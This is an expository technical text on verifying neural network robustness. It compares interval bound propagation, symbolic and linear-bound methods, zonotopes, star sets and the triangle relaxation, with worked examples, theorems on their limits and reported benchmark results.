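The proof turns logical formulas into networks, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. "Not X" becomes 1 − X, "X and Y" becomes a step function applied to X + Y − 1.5, and "X or Y" becomes a step function applied to X + Y − 0.5. Wang and colleagues use steep squashable functions as the steps. The resulting network has a maximum above 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most 1/2 − δ if none does. Finding the maximum to within δ is therefore enough to decide whether such an assignment exists, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

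If an efficient procedure could turn any network into one with tight boxes, a single IBP pass through the new network would give the range of the old one. So no such procedure exists unless P = NP, even if the original network is robust. This worst-case result leaves open whether training on ordinary data can find a network that IBP can verify.

### Three points that no network can handle perfectly

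The theorem for intervals allows an error of δ. Mirman, Baader and Vechev show that no network can avoid this error even for the three points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, labelled minus, plus and minus. The sign of the network's output gives the label. The points are 2 apart, so an ideal classifier is robust around each of them for every radius below 1. No feed-forward ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP prove robustness around all three points for every such radius.

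The proof can be simplified for a network with one input. An ideal classifier f changes sign at −1 and at 1, so f(−1) = f(1) = 0. It is enough to show that whenever a network takes the same value c at −1 and 1, IBP's output interval contains c for some input interval [−s, s] with s < 1.

Suppose the last operation is an addition, f = g + h. Let g equal p at −1 and q at 1. Since f equals c at both points, h equals c − p at −1 and c − q at 1. If p and q differ, then for s close enough to 1, IBP's interval for g contains the midpoint (p + q)/2, and its interval for h contains c − (p + q)/2. These add up to c, so the interval for f contains c. If p = q, then g and h each take equal values at the two ends, and the same argument applies to each. ReLU and multiplication by a constant need only short checks. When c = 0, IBP therefore cannot exclude an output of 0 at some radius below 1, so the proof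 of robustness fails at that radius.

The paper opens with a picture of such a failure, a robust network for which IBP returns [−1, 1] on each of the intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. A second network is easier to work by hand. Mirman and colleagues give a recipe for an ideal classifier with one hidden layer, and for the three points it comes to

f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x + 2) − 2·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x + 4) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 4).

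Between −2 and 2 this equals 1 − |x|, so its true minimum on [−a, a] is 1 − a, which is positive for every a below 1. IBP bounds the first term below by 3 − 1.5a, the second by −2a and the third by −2 − 0.5a, and the last two terms are 0. Its lower bound on the sum is therefore 1 − 4a, so it proves robustness around 0 only for a below 0.25.

A different network does much better with two neurons:

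g(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9).

On [−0.9, 0.9] both neurons are 0, and IBP computes that g is exactly 1. The table shows the radius below which each specification is true and the radius below which IBP proves it.

| Point | True for f and g | Proven for f | Proven for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |

Only the radii from 0.95 to 1 around the middle point are missing for g. Replacing 0.9 by 0.99 and 10 by 100 leaves only those from 0.995 to 1. We can make this gap as small as we like but never close it, which is why the positive and negative theorems do not contradict each other. The positive theorem allows a different network for each tolerance, while the negative theorem is about a single network that has to work for every radius below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the smallest correct output approaches 0, and any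 fixed error eventually exceeds it.

Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for why the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, was about 60% while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. That seems too strong, because the theorem rules out proofs that reach the midpoint between two classes, and the perturbations in image benchmarks are presumably much smaller. The size of the networks and the difficulty of finding them look like better explanations.

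### A stronger limit for one hidden layer

With a single hidden layer, IBP can fail at radii well short of the midpoint between neighboring points. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require the output at each point to be exactly −1 or +1. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP can't prove any network with one hidden layer robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points. It therefore fails on 9 or more points for a radius of 0.5, and on 25 or more for a radius of 0.1.

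As the table shows, the proven radius falls from 0.5 to 0.18 because all five neurons of f switch on as x increases and then stay on, so each one widens the interval at every point further right. Making some neurons switch on as x decreases instead only moves part of the problem to the left end. Another hidden layer can clip away the accumulated width, as in the construction above.

The theorem requires outputs of exactly −1 and +1, a condition the paper's abstract omits. Without this condition, a network could be linear between the points and have the outputs −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. If all its neurons open to the right, the accumulated width grows in proportion to the outputs, and IBP can prove a radius of 0.2 for any number of points. With outputs of −1 and +1, the theorem rules this out for 15 or more points.

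### Functions that a method can bound exactly

A ReLU network always computes a continuous piecewise linear function, one made of finitely many flat pieces. For which of these functions is there a network whose bounds are exact on every box? Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, compared IBP with tighter methods. One of them, the triangle relaxation, encloses the graph of each unstable neuron in the smallest possible triangle. Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several neurons of a layer together. For functions of one input, the results were:

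| Method | All monotone functions | All convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | yes | yes | yes |

IBP can be exact for a rising function because a network can compute the function as a sum of rising steps, each clipped at the top and bottom. All the steps are lowest at the left end of the input interval and highest at the right end, so the bounds stay exact even though IBP treats the steps as independent.

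The function |x| falls and then rises, and IBP is not exact for any ReLU network that computes it. For the obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), IBP returns [0, 2] on [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation bounds the two neurons from above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, x cancels and the upper bound is 1, which gives the exact range [0, 1].

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even on the larger of x and y, which equals y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the relaxation bounds the neuron above by (x − y + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the total. At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. No other network for this function makes the relaxation exact. Any such network has a point on the line x = y near which every neuron either switches exactly on that line or does not switch at all. Near that point, replacing the network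 with the one-neuron version does not loosen the bounds, and the one-neuron version is not exact.

This limit applies to networks built from ReLUs and affine layers. The interval rule for max-pooling gives the exact answer because it handles the maximum as a single operation.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether treating whole layers together removes the limit. On a given network it does not. In their example, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], the hidden values are

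u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

and later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The hidden values can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The true minimum of the output is 1. A convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), where the output would be 0. So every method that encloses each layer's values in a convex set gets a lower bound of 0 or less, and on this network the best of them does no better than IBP, which also gives 0. In other networks the error can be as large as one likes, and it persists if the constraints span any fixed number of layers.

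However, Mao and colleagues prove that every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, can be represented by a network that some layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. They convert an existing network into such a network by adding a polynomial number of ReLU neurons that leave its function unchanged. For the maximum of several inputs in [0, 1], a fairly weak multi-neuron relaxation is enough, and it need not become stronger as the number of inputs grows.

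## Symbolic propagation and linear bounds

The box bound on the running example is loose because IBP does not track that both hidden neurons depend on x1 and x2. For each neuron, symbolic propagation stores a formula in terms of the inputs instead of two numbers. It substitutes the input ranges only at the end, after cancelling terms where possible.

For example, if we move the input box of the running example to x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1], both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie in [1, 4], so both neurons are active on the whole box and output their inputs unchanged. IBP adds [1, 4] to [1, 4] and gets [2, 8]. Adding the formulas instead gives (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, whose exact range is [4, 6].

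*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* introduced ReluVal, a verifier that uses symbolic propagation, in 2018. In the paper's example, a steering angle equals (2x + 3y) − (x + y), where x is the distance to an intruder, in [4, 6], and y is its angle of approach, in [1, 5]. Boxes give the range [0, 22], but the formula simplifies to x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16], so the steering angle must stay below 20.

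The symbolic result is exact as long as no neuron switches between active and inactive within the input box. All loss of precision comes from unstable neurons, which may switch.

### Neurons that may switch

In the original running example, x1 + x2 ranges over [−2, 2], and no linear formula equals ReLU(x1 + x2) on that range, so ReluVal uses constants instead. It keeps a lower and an upper formula for each neuron, and a negative weight swaps their roles in the next layer. At an unstable neuron, it replaces the lower formula with 0. It replaces the upper formula with its maximum, unless that formula is never negative, in which case it can keep it. Both hidden neurons therefore get the bounds [0, 2], and the bound on y is [0, 4] again.

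In exact arithmetic, this method is never looser than IBP. IBP computes the sum of the formulas' separate maxima, and the maximum of their sum is at most that. The constants at an unstable neuron are also no worse than IBP's.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, represent the output of an unstable neuron with a fresh symbol s, record its range, and treat it as another input. This preserves any later cancellation. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], a first neuron computes z = ReLU(x), the next layer computes p = z + 1 and q = z + 2, and the output is q − p. The output is always 1. IBP and ReluVal both bound p by [1, 2] and q by [2, 3], which gives [0, 2] for the output. With the fresh symbol, the output is (s + 2) − (s + 1) = 1.

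Fresh symbols don't tighten the bound in the running example. The two neurons become s1 and s2, each in [0, 2], and nothing cancels in s1 + s2, so the bound is still [0, 4]. The fresh symbols discard each neuron's relation to the inputs, which is the relation that matters here.

Symbols can be added to any abstract domain, whose bounds determine which neurons are active, inactive or unstable. For each active neuron, the method adds the symbolic equation to the domain's description, which may tighten the bounds enough to show that more neurons in later layers are active or inactive. Yang and colleagues prove that for fully connected ReLU networks with a box of inputs, boxes with symbols are at least as precise as zonotopes (centrally symmetric polytopes) without them, and that adding symbols to zonotopes gives no further precision. With max-pooling, however, zonotopes with symbols can be more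 precise than boxes with symbols. For example, if a and b lie in [−1, 1], the larger of 2 + a + b and 2 + a − b lies in [1, 4]. Zonotopes with symbols give this range, while boxes with symbols give only [0, 4].

### Two lines around each neuron

A better idea is to keep some of the relation between an unstable neuron and its input. Let the input h lie in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The graph of ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). ReLU is convex, so the straight line that joins the two end points never falls below the graph:

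ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

The gap is largest at h = 0, where the line has height −ul/(u − l). In the running example l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is h/2 + 1 and the largest gap is 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, as they did when both neurons were active. The bound of 3 is halfway between IBP's 4 and the true maximum of 2, but it still doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5. If x1 and x2 lie in [−a, a], the same calculation gives 3a, so linear bounds prove the specification for a up to 0.83, compared with 0.625 for IBP.

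The lower bound on each ReLU can be any line αh with α between 0 and 1, because αh is at most h when h is positive and at most 0 when h is negative. If both neurons use the same α, the lower bound on y is 2α·x1.

| Slope α | Lower bound as a formula | Its minimum on the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | x1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2·x1 | −2 |

The true minimum is 0, so only α = 0 gives the exact answer here.

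Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) justifies this slope as the one with the smallest worst-case error. The line αh is too low by (1 − α)u at the right end and by α|l| at the left end, and the larger of these errors is smallest when they are equal, which happens at α = u/(u − l). On the running example, Neurify's lines give y in [−1, 3]. In the paper's tests, these lines removed on average 59.64% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's constants did.

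DeepPoly, a verifier by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, minimises the area between the two lines instead. That area is

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2,

which is linear in α, so the smallest value is always at α = 0 or α = 1. DeepPoly takes 0 if |l| is at least u and 1 otherwise. In the running example all slopes give the same area, DeepPoly takes 0, and y lies in [0, 3]. The running example is in fact the first part of the network that Singh and colleagues use to explain their method, and they get the same interval.

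Neither rule accounts for how the rest of the network uses the neuron, which matters more than the worst-case error or the area.

A third tool, CROWN, does not fix the slope of either bounding line. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, show that an earlier method called Fast-Lin is the special case in which the two lines are parallel. Singh and colleagues add that DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes, has the same precision as Fast-Lin on fully connected ReLU networks. DeepZ therefore gives y an upper bound of 3, whereas boxes with fresh symbols give 4. This is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues but limits where it applies, because their proof assumes that a zonotope loses all relations at an unstable neuron, and DeepZ keeps some.

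Linear bounds also work for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, which curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the input interval contains 0, CROWN's upper line starts on the curve at the left end and touches it again at a point to the right of 0, which CROWN finds numerically. DeepPoly avoids this search by drawing a line through the right end of the curve, using the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. For inputs in [−1, 1], the sigmoid rises from 0.269 to 0.731, CROWN's line from 0.269 to 0.740 and DeepPoly's from 0.338 to 0.731, so CROWN's line is tighter on average.

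### Back-substitution

ReluVal and Neurify work forwards and express each neuron in terms of the inputs as soon as they reach it. DeepPoly and CROWN keep only the local lines and work backwards from the quantity they want to bound. For an upper bound, the procedure is:

1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
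3. Write the result in terms of the neurons one layer earlier, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the inputs are left.

The result is a linear function a·x + c. If every input may move by at most ε from a centre x₀, its maximum is

a·x₀ + c + ε·(|a1| + |a2| + ...).

In the running example, a = (1, 0), c = 2, x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, so the upper bound is 3. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for other distance measures, which replaces the sum of absolute values with a different norm of a. For a lower bound, the lines in step 2 swap places.

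Back-substitution can give tighter bounds than forward propagation because terms combine before linear bounds replace them. In the example with p = z + 1 and q = z + 2, back-substitution starts from q − p, where z cancels, and gets exactly 1. Neurify's forward formulas put p between x/2 + 1 and x/2 + 1.5, and q between x/2 + 2 and x/2 + 2.5. Subtracting these gives only [0.5, 1.5], because they no longer contain the shared z that would have cancelled.

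An example from Singh and colleagues shows how this helps in classification. Their network extends the running example with a second neuron r in the next layer and has two class scores, A = ReLU(y) + r + 1 and B = r. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 5.5] for A and [0, 2] for B, which overlap. Back-substitution from A − B cancels r and gives [1, 4], so A is always the higher score. Merging the last layer with the specification gives IBP the same cancellation, but back-substitution repeats it at every layer.

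### Why the bounds can be trusted

Suppose a neuron z = ReLU(h) has weight c in the current formula. If c is positive, cz is at most c times the upper line. If c is negative, cz is at most c times the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Each replacement in step 2 can therefore raise the formula's value but never lower it. The algebra between replacements leaves the value unchanged, so the final maximum is at least the true maximum.

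The lines are valid only if l and u enclose the neuron's input. The verifier computes these bounds by running the same procedure on every neuron, layer by layer, starting with the first hidden layer. By induction over the layers, all the bounds are sound.

This proof assumes exact arithmetic. ReluVal, Neurify and DeepPoly round their bounds outwards to allow for floating-point error, while Singh and colleagues say that Fast-Lin does not. Yang and colleagues call ReluVal's propagation unsound, but the section they cite criticises tools that rely on floating-point linear programming solvers and does not list ReluVal among them.

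The methods are incomplete. In the running example, y ≤ 2.5 is true, but they can't prove it because their upper bound is 3. Changing the slopes of the lower lines can't reduce this bound, because both neurons have positive weight, so only their upper lines enter the calculation. A verifier has to split such a case or use a tighter relaxation to decide it.

In DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues allow only one lower and one upper line per neuron, to keep the number of bounds from growing exponentially. The lower lines 0 and h are both valid, and each is better on one side. Keeping both would give four lower bounds on y in the running example: 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. With p neurons of positive weight, it would give 2ᵖ.

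### Cost compared with boxes

For each formula, a forward method stores one coefficient per input and a constant. With d inputs, it therefore takes about d + 1 times as much computation as IBP, which is 6 times as much for an ACAS Xu network and 785 times as much for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

The number of multiplications in back-substitution grows with the square of the network's depth. For a network with L layers of n neurons each, IBP needs about 2n²L multiplications. Going back from a neuron in layer k takes about kn² multiplications, and the verifier has to do this for both the lower and the upper bound of every neuron, so the total is about n³L². For nine layers of 200 neurons, this is about 900 times as many as IBP needs.

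Singh and colleagues describe saving time by substituting back to the input for only some neurons, or by stopping at an intermediate layer and using its numerical bounds. Both methods give looser results. The bounds of neurons within a layer don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute them in parallel.

The first tools each supported a fixed list of layer types. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) extended CROWN to arbitrary computational graphs, in which each operation only needs its own rule for linear bounds. The accompanying open-source library, auto_LiRPA, handles architectures such as DenseNet, ResNeXt and Transformers. The bounds are differentiable, so people can use them in training. Xu, Shi and Zhang also bounded the effect of changing a network's parameters instead of its inputs, and used this to train a network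 whose loss surface is provably flat.

### Choosing the slopes by gradient ascent

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can search for the values that give the tightest one. Alpha-CROWN does this. Xu, Zhang and colleagues developed it in *Fast and Complete* (2020) as a fast bounding step for a complete solver.

A network with one input shows how it works. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2, with x in [−1, 3].

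A second neuron can compute the x/2 term, because ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1 on this interval. The function equals |x|/2, so its true minimum is 0. With slope α, the lower bound is the minimum of (α − 1/2)x on [−1, 3]. For α above 1/2, that minimum is 1/2 − α, at x = −1. For α below 1/2, it is 3(α − 1/2), at x = 3.

| Method | Slope α | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | none | −1.5 |
| DeepPoly's rule | 1 | −0.5 |
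| Neurify's rule | 3/4 | −0.25 |
| Best slope | 1/2 | 0 |

Gradient ascent can start from DeepPoly's choice, α = 1. There the bound rises by 1 for every unit that α falls, so a step of 0.1 gives α = 0.9 and a bound of −0.4. After five such steps, α is 1/2 and the bound is exact. A real network has one or more slopes for every unstable neuron, and the program computes all the derivatives together, as in training. The bound is sound at every step, so stopping early only leaves it looser than it could be.

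For given values of l and u at the hidden neurons, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program built on the triangle relaxation, which uses both lower lines of every neuron at once. This follows from a proof, cited by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, that the slopes correspond to the variables of that program's dual. The same bound can therefore be obtained without solving the linear program.

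Alpha-CROWN can do better still, because the slopes also affect l and u. Continue the example with one more neuron, and let the output be

w = ReLU(f) − f.

The value of w is always 0 because f is never negative. DeepPoly's slope gives the interval [−0.5, 1.5] for f, so the new neuron looks unstable and its upper line is 0.75·f + 0.375. A linear program that uses this interval can only show that w is at most 0.375. With the best slope, the lower end of the interval for f is 0, so the new neuron is active, ReLU(f) equals f, and the upper bound on w is exactly 0.

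The verifier from this work, α,β-CROWN, uses a further technique, beta-CROWN, when it splits neurons into cases. Because of the advantage over linear programs, it does not use a linear programming solver to tighten bounds, according to its description in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

### When boxes are tighter

Linear bounds do not always improve on boxes. Neurify's interval for the running example, [−1, 3], has a looser lower bound than IBP's [0, 4]. The lower line h/2 is negative when h is, so it allows negative outputs, which a ReLU can never produce.

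A more serious case is the clipped version of the running example, y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), for which IBP is exact. DeepPoly bounds y by [0, 3], so the input of the clipping neuron, 2 − y, lies in [−1, 2]. Because the positive side is longer, the area rule picks slope 1 for the lower bound. ReLU(2 − y) is then bounded below by 2 − y, which gives y′ ≤ y ≤ 3 and loses the clip at 2. As a result, DeepPoly fails to prove y′ ≤ 2.5, which IBP does prove.

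With a general slope α for the clipping neuron, the upper bound on y′ is 2 + α, so gradient ascent moves α to 0 and recovers the exact bound. It is simpler to also run IBP and keep the tighter bound at each end. Both intervals contain every possible output, so their intersection does too. For the original running example, combining Neurify with IBP gives [0, 3].

DeepPoly also stores a numerical interval for each neuron, but this doesn't help here. When it uses the slope 1, it records l as the lower end of the ReLU's output, even though 0 would be a valid bound. Singh and colleagues do this on purpose, because their rules need the stored interval to contain everything the two lines allow, and the line h allows negative values.

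### What the early tools achieved

These results date from 2018 and 2019 and are of historical interest.

ReluVal combined symbolic intervals with repeated splitting of the input box. It proved φ1 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks in about four hours. Reluplex, the complete solver of Katz and colleagues, had spent more than five days on φ1 in total and timed out on four of the networks. The average speed-up was about 200-fold, according to the paper, but it varied widely. On φ2 the two tools took almost the same time (117,243 seconds against 123,420), while on one of the new specifications ReluVal took 0.1 seconds and Reluplex took 43 minutes. Compared with plain boxes, symbolic intervals roughly halved the average number of successive splits and cut the running time by 99.99%.

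ReluVal was less successful on images. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, it proved 956 of 1,000 random test images robust when each pixel could change by 1 (presumably on a scale from 0 to 255), and 721 when each could change by 2. The share fell quickly for larger changes.

Yang and colleagues tested fresh symbols on digit classifiers with up to 1,800 hidden neurons and on a convolutional network with 12,412. Their perturbation δ is unusual and makes the problem easier, because only pixels with values of at least 1 − δ may change, and they may only get brighter, up to 1. On the 1,800-neuron network, they counted the neurons each method could show to be stable around one image.

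| δ | Boxes | Boxes with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 469 | 1,773 |
| 0.4 | 271 | 741 |
| 0.6 | 177 | 263 |

Symbolic propagation works very well while most neurons are stable, but its advantage shrinks as the input box grows. On a network with 60 neurons and δ = 0.6, it narrowed the interval for one class score from [−24.6, 17.8] to [−6.8, −0.5]. On the network with 1,800 neurons, it narrowed the interval from about [−207,000, 231,000] to [−71,000, 79,000], which is about a third as wide but still too wide to be useful. In a separate test of that network on another image, boxes alone took 112 seconds and did not prove robustness for any of the perturbations tested. Boxes with symbols took 643 seconds and proved robustness up to δ = 0.3.

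They also passed their bounds to Reluplex, so that it would not have to consider both cases for neurons already known to be stable. Over 25 robustness queries, the total time fell from 9.2 hours to 1.4. On one query, Reluplex alone reported a counterexample, but Reluplex with the bounds reported that none exists. Yang and colleagues mention that other researchers had already found false counterexamples from Reluplex and attributed them to its floating-point solver, which could explain the conflict.

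CROWN applied linear bounds to larger networks. Zhang and colleagues found that it could prove robustness to perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. On a network with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute per image on a single processor core.

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ on networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons. They used the first 100 test images of each dataset, left out those the network misclassified, and let every pixel change by up to ε. The table gives the share of images each tool proved robust. DiffAI is a training method that uses abstract interpretation to make networks easier to verify.

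| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepPoly | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 layers | 1,810 | 0.01 | 69% | 46% |
| Digits, 4 layers | 4,106 | 0.01 | 79% | 58% |
| Digits, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 80% | 23% |
| Digits, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 94% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 7,178 | 0.001 | 84% | 64% |
| Digits, convolutional, DiffAI | 34,688 | 0.2 | 78% | 79% |
| Digits, convolutional, DiffAI | 34,688 | 0.3 | 43% | 37% |
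| Digits, convolutional, DiffAI | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |

DeepPoly was clearly better than DeepZ on the fully connected networks, and faster. On the convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, the results were much closer and DeepZ was faster, taking 133 seconds per image on the largest network compared with DeepPoly's 400. Singh and colleagues explain that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others, and that zonotopes take better advantage of this. At ε = 0.2 DeepZ even proved slightly more, so DeepPoly's method of bounding each neuron with one line above and one below does not always give the best results.

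In their last experiment, they tried to prove that a network recognises one image of a 3 when every pixel changes by up to 0.001 and the image is then rotated by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images also contains many images that are not rotations of a 3, and DeepPoly failed on it however precisely they computed the box. They succeeded by dividing the range of angles into 220 parts of half a degree and verifying a separate box for each, which took about eight minutes.

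## Zonotopes, polyhedra and the limits of convex relaxations

A zonotope describes each variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms e1, e2, ..., each ranging over [−1, 1]. It records dependence between variables by letting them share noise terms. If p = 3 + e1 and q = 5 + e1, each ranges over an interval of width 2, but q − p is always 2. A box is the special case in which no two variables share a term.

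Affine layers lose no precision, because they only require multiplying and adding the centres and coefficients. In the running example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the first layer gives h1 = e1 + e2 and h2 = e1 − e2. These formulas describe exactly the diamond that IBP encloses in a box of twice the area. The radius of each variable's interval is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so h1 and h2 each lie in [−2, 2].

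### A strip around each unstable neuron

Let the input h of a ReLU lie in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. DeepZ, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, encloses the graph in a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ. Like Neurify's lines, they have the slope λ = u/(u − l), which makes the strip as narrow as possible. The lower line is λh and the strip has height −λl, so for every h in the interval there is some e in [−1, 1] with

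ReLU(h) = λh + μ + μe, where μ = −λl/2.

The program doesn't know e, so it adds a new noise term. In the running example λ and μ are both 1/2, and the hidden values become

(e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2 and (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2.

Their sum is 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2, so y lies in [−1, 3].

Neurify's two lines gave the same interval as a zonotope, but a zonotope also keeps the new noise term. In the earlier example with z = ReLU(x), p = z + 1 and q = z + 2, Neurify bounded q − p only by [0.5, 1.5]. A zonotope gives exactly 1 in a single forward pass, because p and q contain the same noise term and it cancels.

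DeepZ also handles the sigmoid and tanh. Its slope λ is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the input interval. The curve minus λh then never decreases on the interval, so the difference between its values at the two ends is the height of the strip. On [−1, 1], the sigmoid stays within 0.035 of the line 0.5 + 0.197h.

Each variable needs a centre, one coefficient per input and one per unstable neuron so far. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and 1,800 unstable neurons can therefore need up to 2,585 numbers for each class score, while IBP stores two. The work is still mostly matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs. CORA, a verifier in the 2026 competition, passes zonotopes through the network in batches on a GPU, as Ladner and colleagues report. Another entrant, PyRAT, used zonotopes to handle the new specifications that relate several networks or inputs. Zonotopes suit these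 specifications because two copies of a network can share noise terms for the inputs they have in common.

### Neither shape contains the other

In the running example, the exact set for the two hidden values is a triangle of area 2, and IBP's box has area 4. DeepZ's zonotope is an octagon of area 7, but it gives a better upper bound on y than the box because it cuts off the corner (2, 2). Most of its extra area lies where one of the hidden values is negative, which also makes its lower bound on y worse.

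The box can also give the tighter bound on a real specification. For y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), the clipped version of the running example, IBP gives the exact maximum of 2, whereas DeepZ gives 2.75 and fails to prove y′ ≤ 2.5. As with linear bounds, a verifier can intersect the two results. For the hidden values of the running example, this gives a pentagon with y in [0, 3]. But every zonotope has a centre of symmetry and this pentagon doesn't, so a verifier that continues with zonotopes can't store it exactly.

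This difficulty shaped an earlier tool, *AI2*, which Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) called the first sound and scalable analyser for deep neural networks. They expressed network layers in terms of classic abstract interpretation so that they could use existing abstract domains unchanged. For each ReLU, AI2 splits the current set into a part where the neuron's input is positive and a part where it is negative, sets the neuron to 0 in the negative part, and joins the two parts. It can do this with boxes, zonotopes, or bounded powersets, which keep up to a fixed number of boxes or zonotopes separate before joining any.

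In the running example, four zonotopes keep all the cases separate and give the exact upper bound on y, which is 2. If the program uses two zonotopes, splitting only the first neuron and applying the DeepZ rule to the second, the bound is still 3. With a single zonotope, cutting and joining both need approximation, since half of the input square is a triangle, which is not a zonotope. The DeepZ paper criticises AI2's treatment of ReLU as slow and imprecise, and the strip avoids both cutting and joining.

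### Polyhedra and star sets

A convex polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, and a bounded one is also called a polytope. Polyhedra can represent any mixture of linear relations between variables. The triangle of hidden values in the running example is one of them:

z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0, z1 + z2 ≤ 2.

The last inequality is y ≤ 2, so a method that finds the smallest polyhedron around the hidden values proves the specification. An affine map turns a polytope into another polytope, but ReLU turns a polytope into a union of several polytopes, which is convex here but usually isn't.

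General polyhedra are impractical for layers with hundreds of neurons because the list of inequalities can become too long. A zonotope with 20 noise terms and 10 variables takes 210 numbers to store, but describing the same set can take 335,920 inequalities, one for each face. In n dimensions, a zonotope with p noise terms has up to 2·C(p, n − 1) faces, where C(p, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the p terms.

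Star sets avoid writing out the faces. A star set has a centre and coefficients like a zonotope, but its noise terms may range over any polyhedron instead of a box. An affine map changes only the centre and the coefficients, and cutting the set with a linear inequality adds one constraint on the noise terms. Both operations are exact and take little computation. However, finding a neuron's range requires solving a linear program, while a zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values.

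Splitting a star set at every unstable neuron handles ReLU exactly. This reproduces the four cases of the running example and can require 2ⁿ sets for n neurons. Alternatively, one can keep a single set and relax each neuron. NNV, another 2026 entrant, first searches for counterexamples by simulation, then tries coarser and finer star-set approximations. If these fail, it uses exact analysis when the network allows it.

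### The triangle relaxation

The tightest convex set around the graph of one unstable ReLU is a triangle. For a neuron with input h in [l, u] and output a, its three sides are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, and a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

DeepZ replaces the triangle's two lower sides with a single line parallel to the upper one, and DeepPoly keeps one of the two. If a verifier keeps all three sides for every unstable neuron and adds the equations of the affine layers and the bounds on the inputs, maximizing the output under these constraints is a linear program.

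In the running example, the upper sides are the same lines that gave y ≤ x1 + 2, so the maximum of a1 + a2 is again 3. It is reached, for instance, at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a1 = a2 = 1.5, where the real network outputs 2. The minimum is 0, so the result is [0, 3], the same as DeepPoly's.

No other convex relaxation of the individual neurons can improve on the bound of 3. The graph of ReLU on [−2, 2] contains (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so any convex set containing the graph also contains (1, 1.5), which lies on the line between them. A relaxation that handles each neuron's input-output pair separately must therefore allow both neurons to output 1.5 at the same time.

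### The convex relaxation barrier

This argument applies to a large family of verifiers. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN and DeepPoly all approximately solve the triangle program or a looser version of it. Other methods work on the dual problem, which gives each equation of the network a multiplier. Every choice of multipliers yields a valid bound, but Salman and colleagues prove that the best choice gives the same bound as the triangle program, even when the dual starts from the exact ReLU equations.

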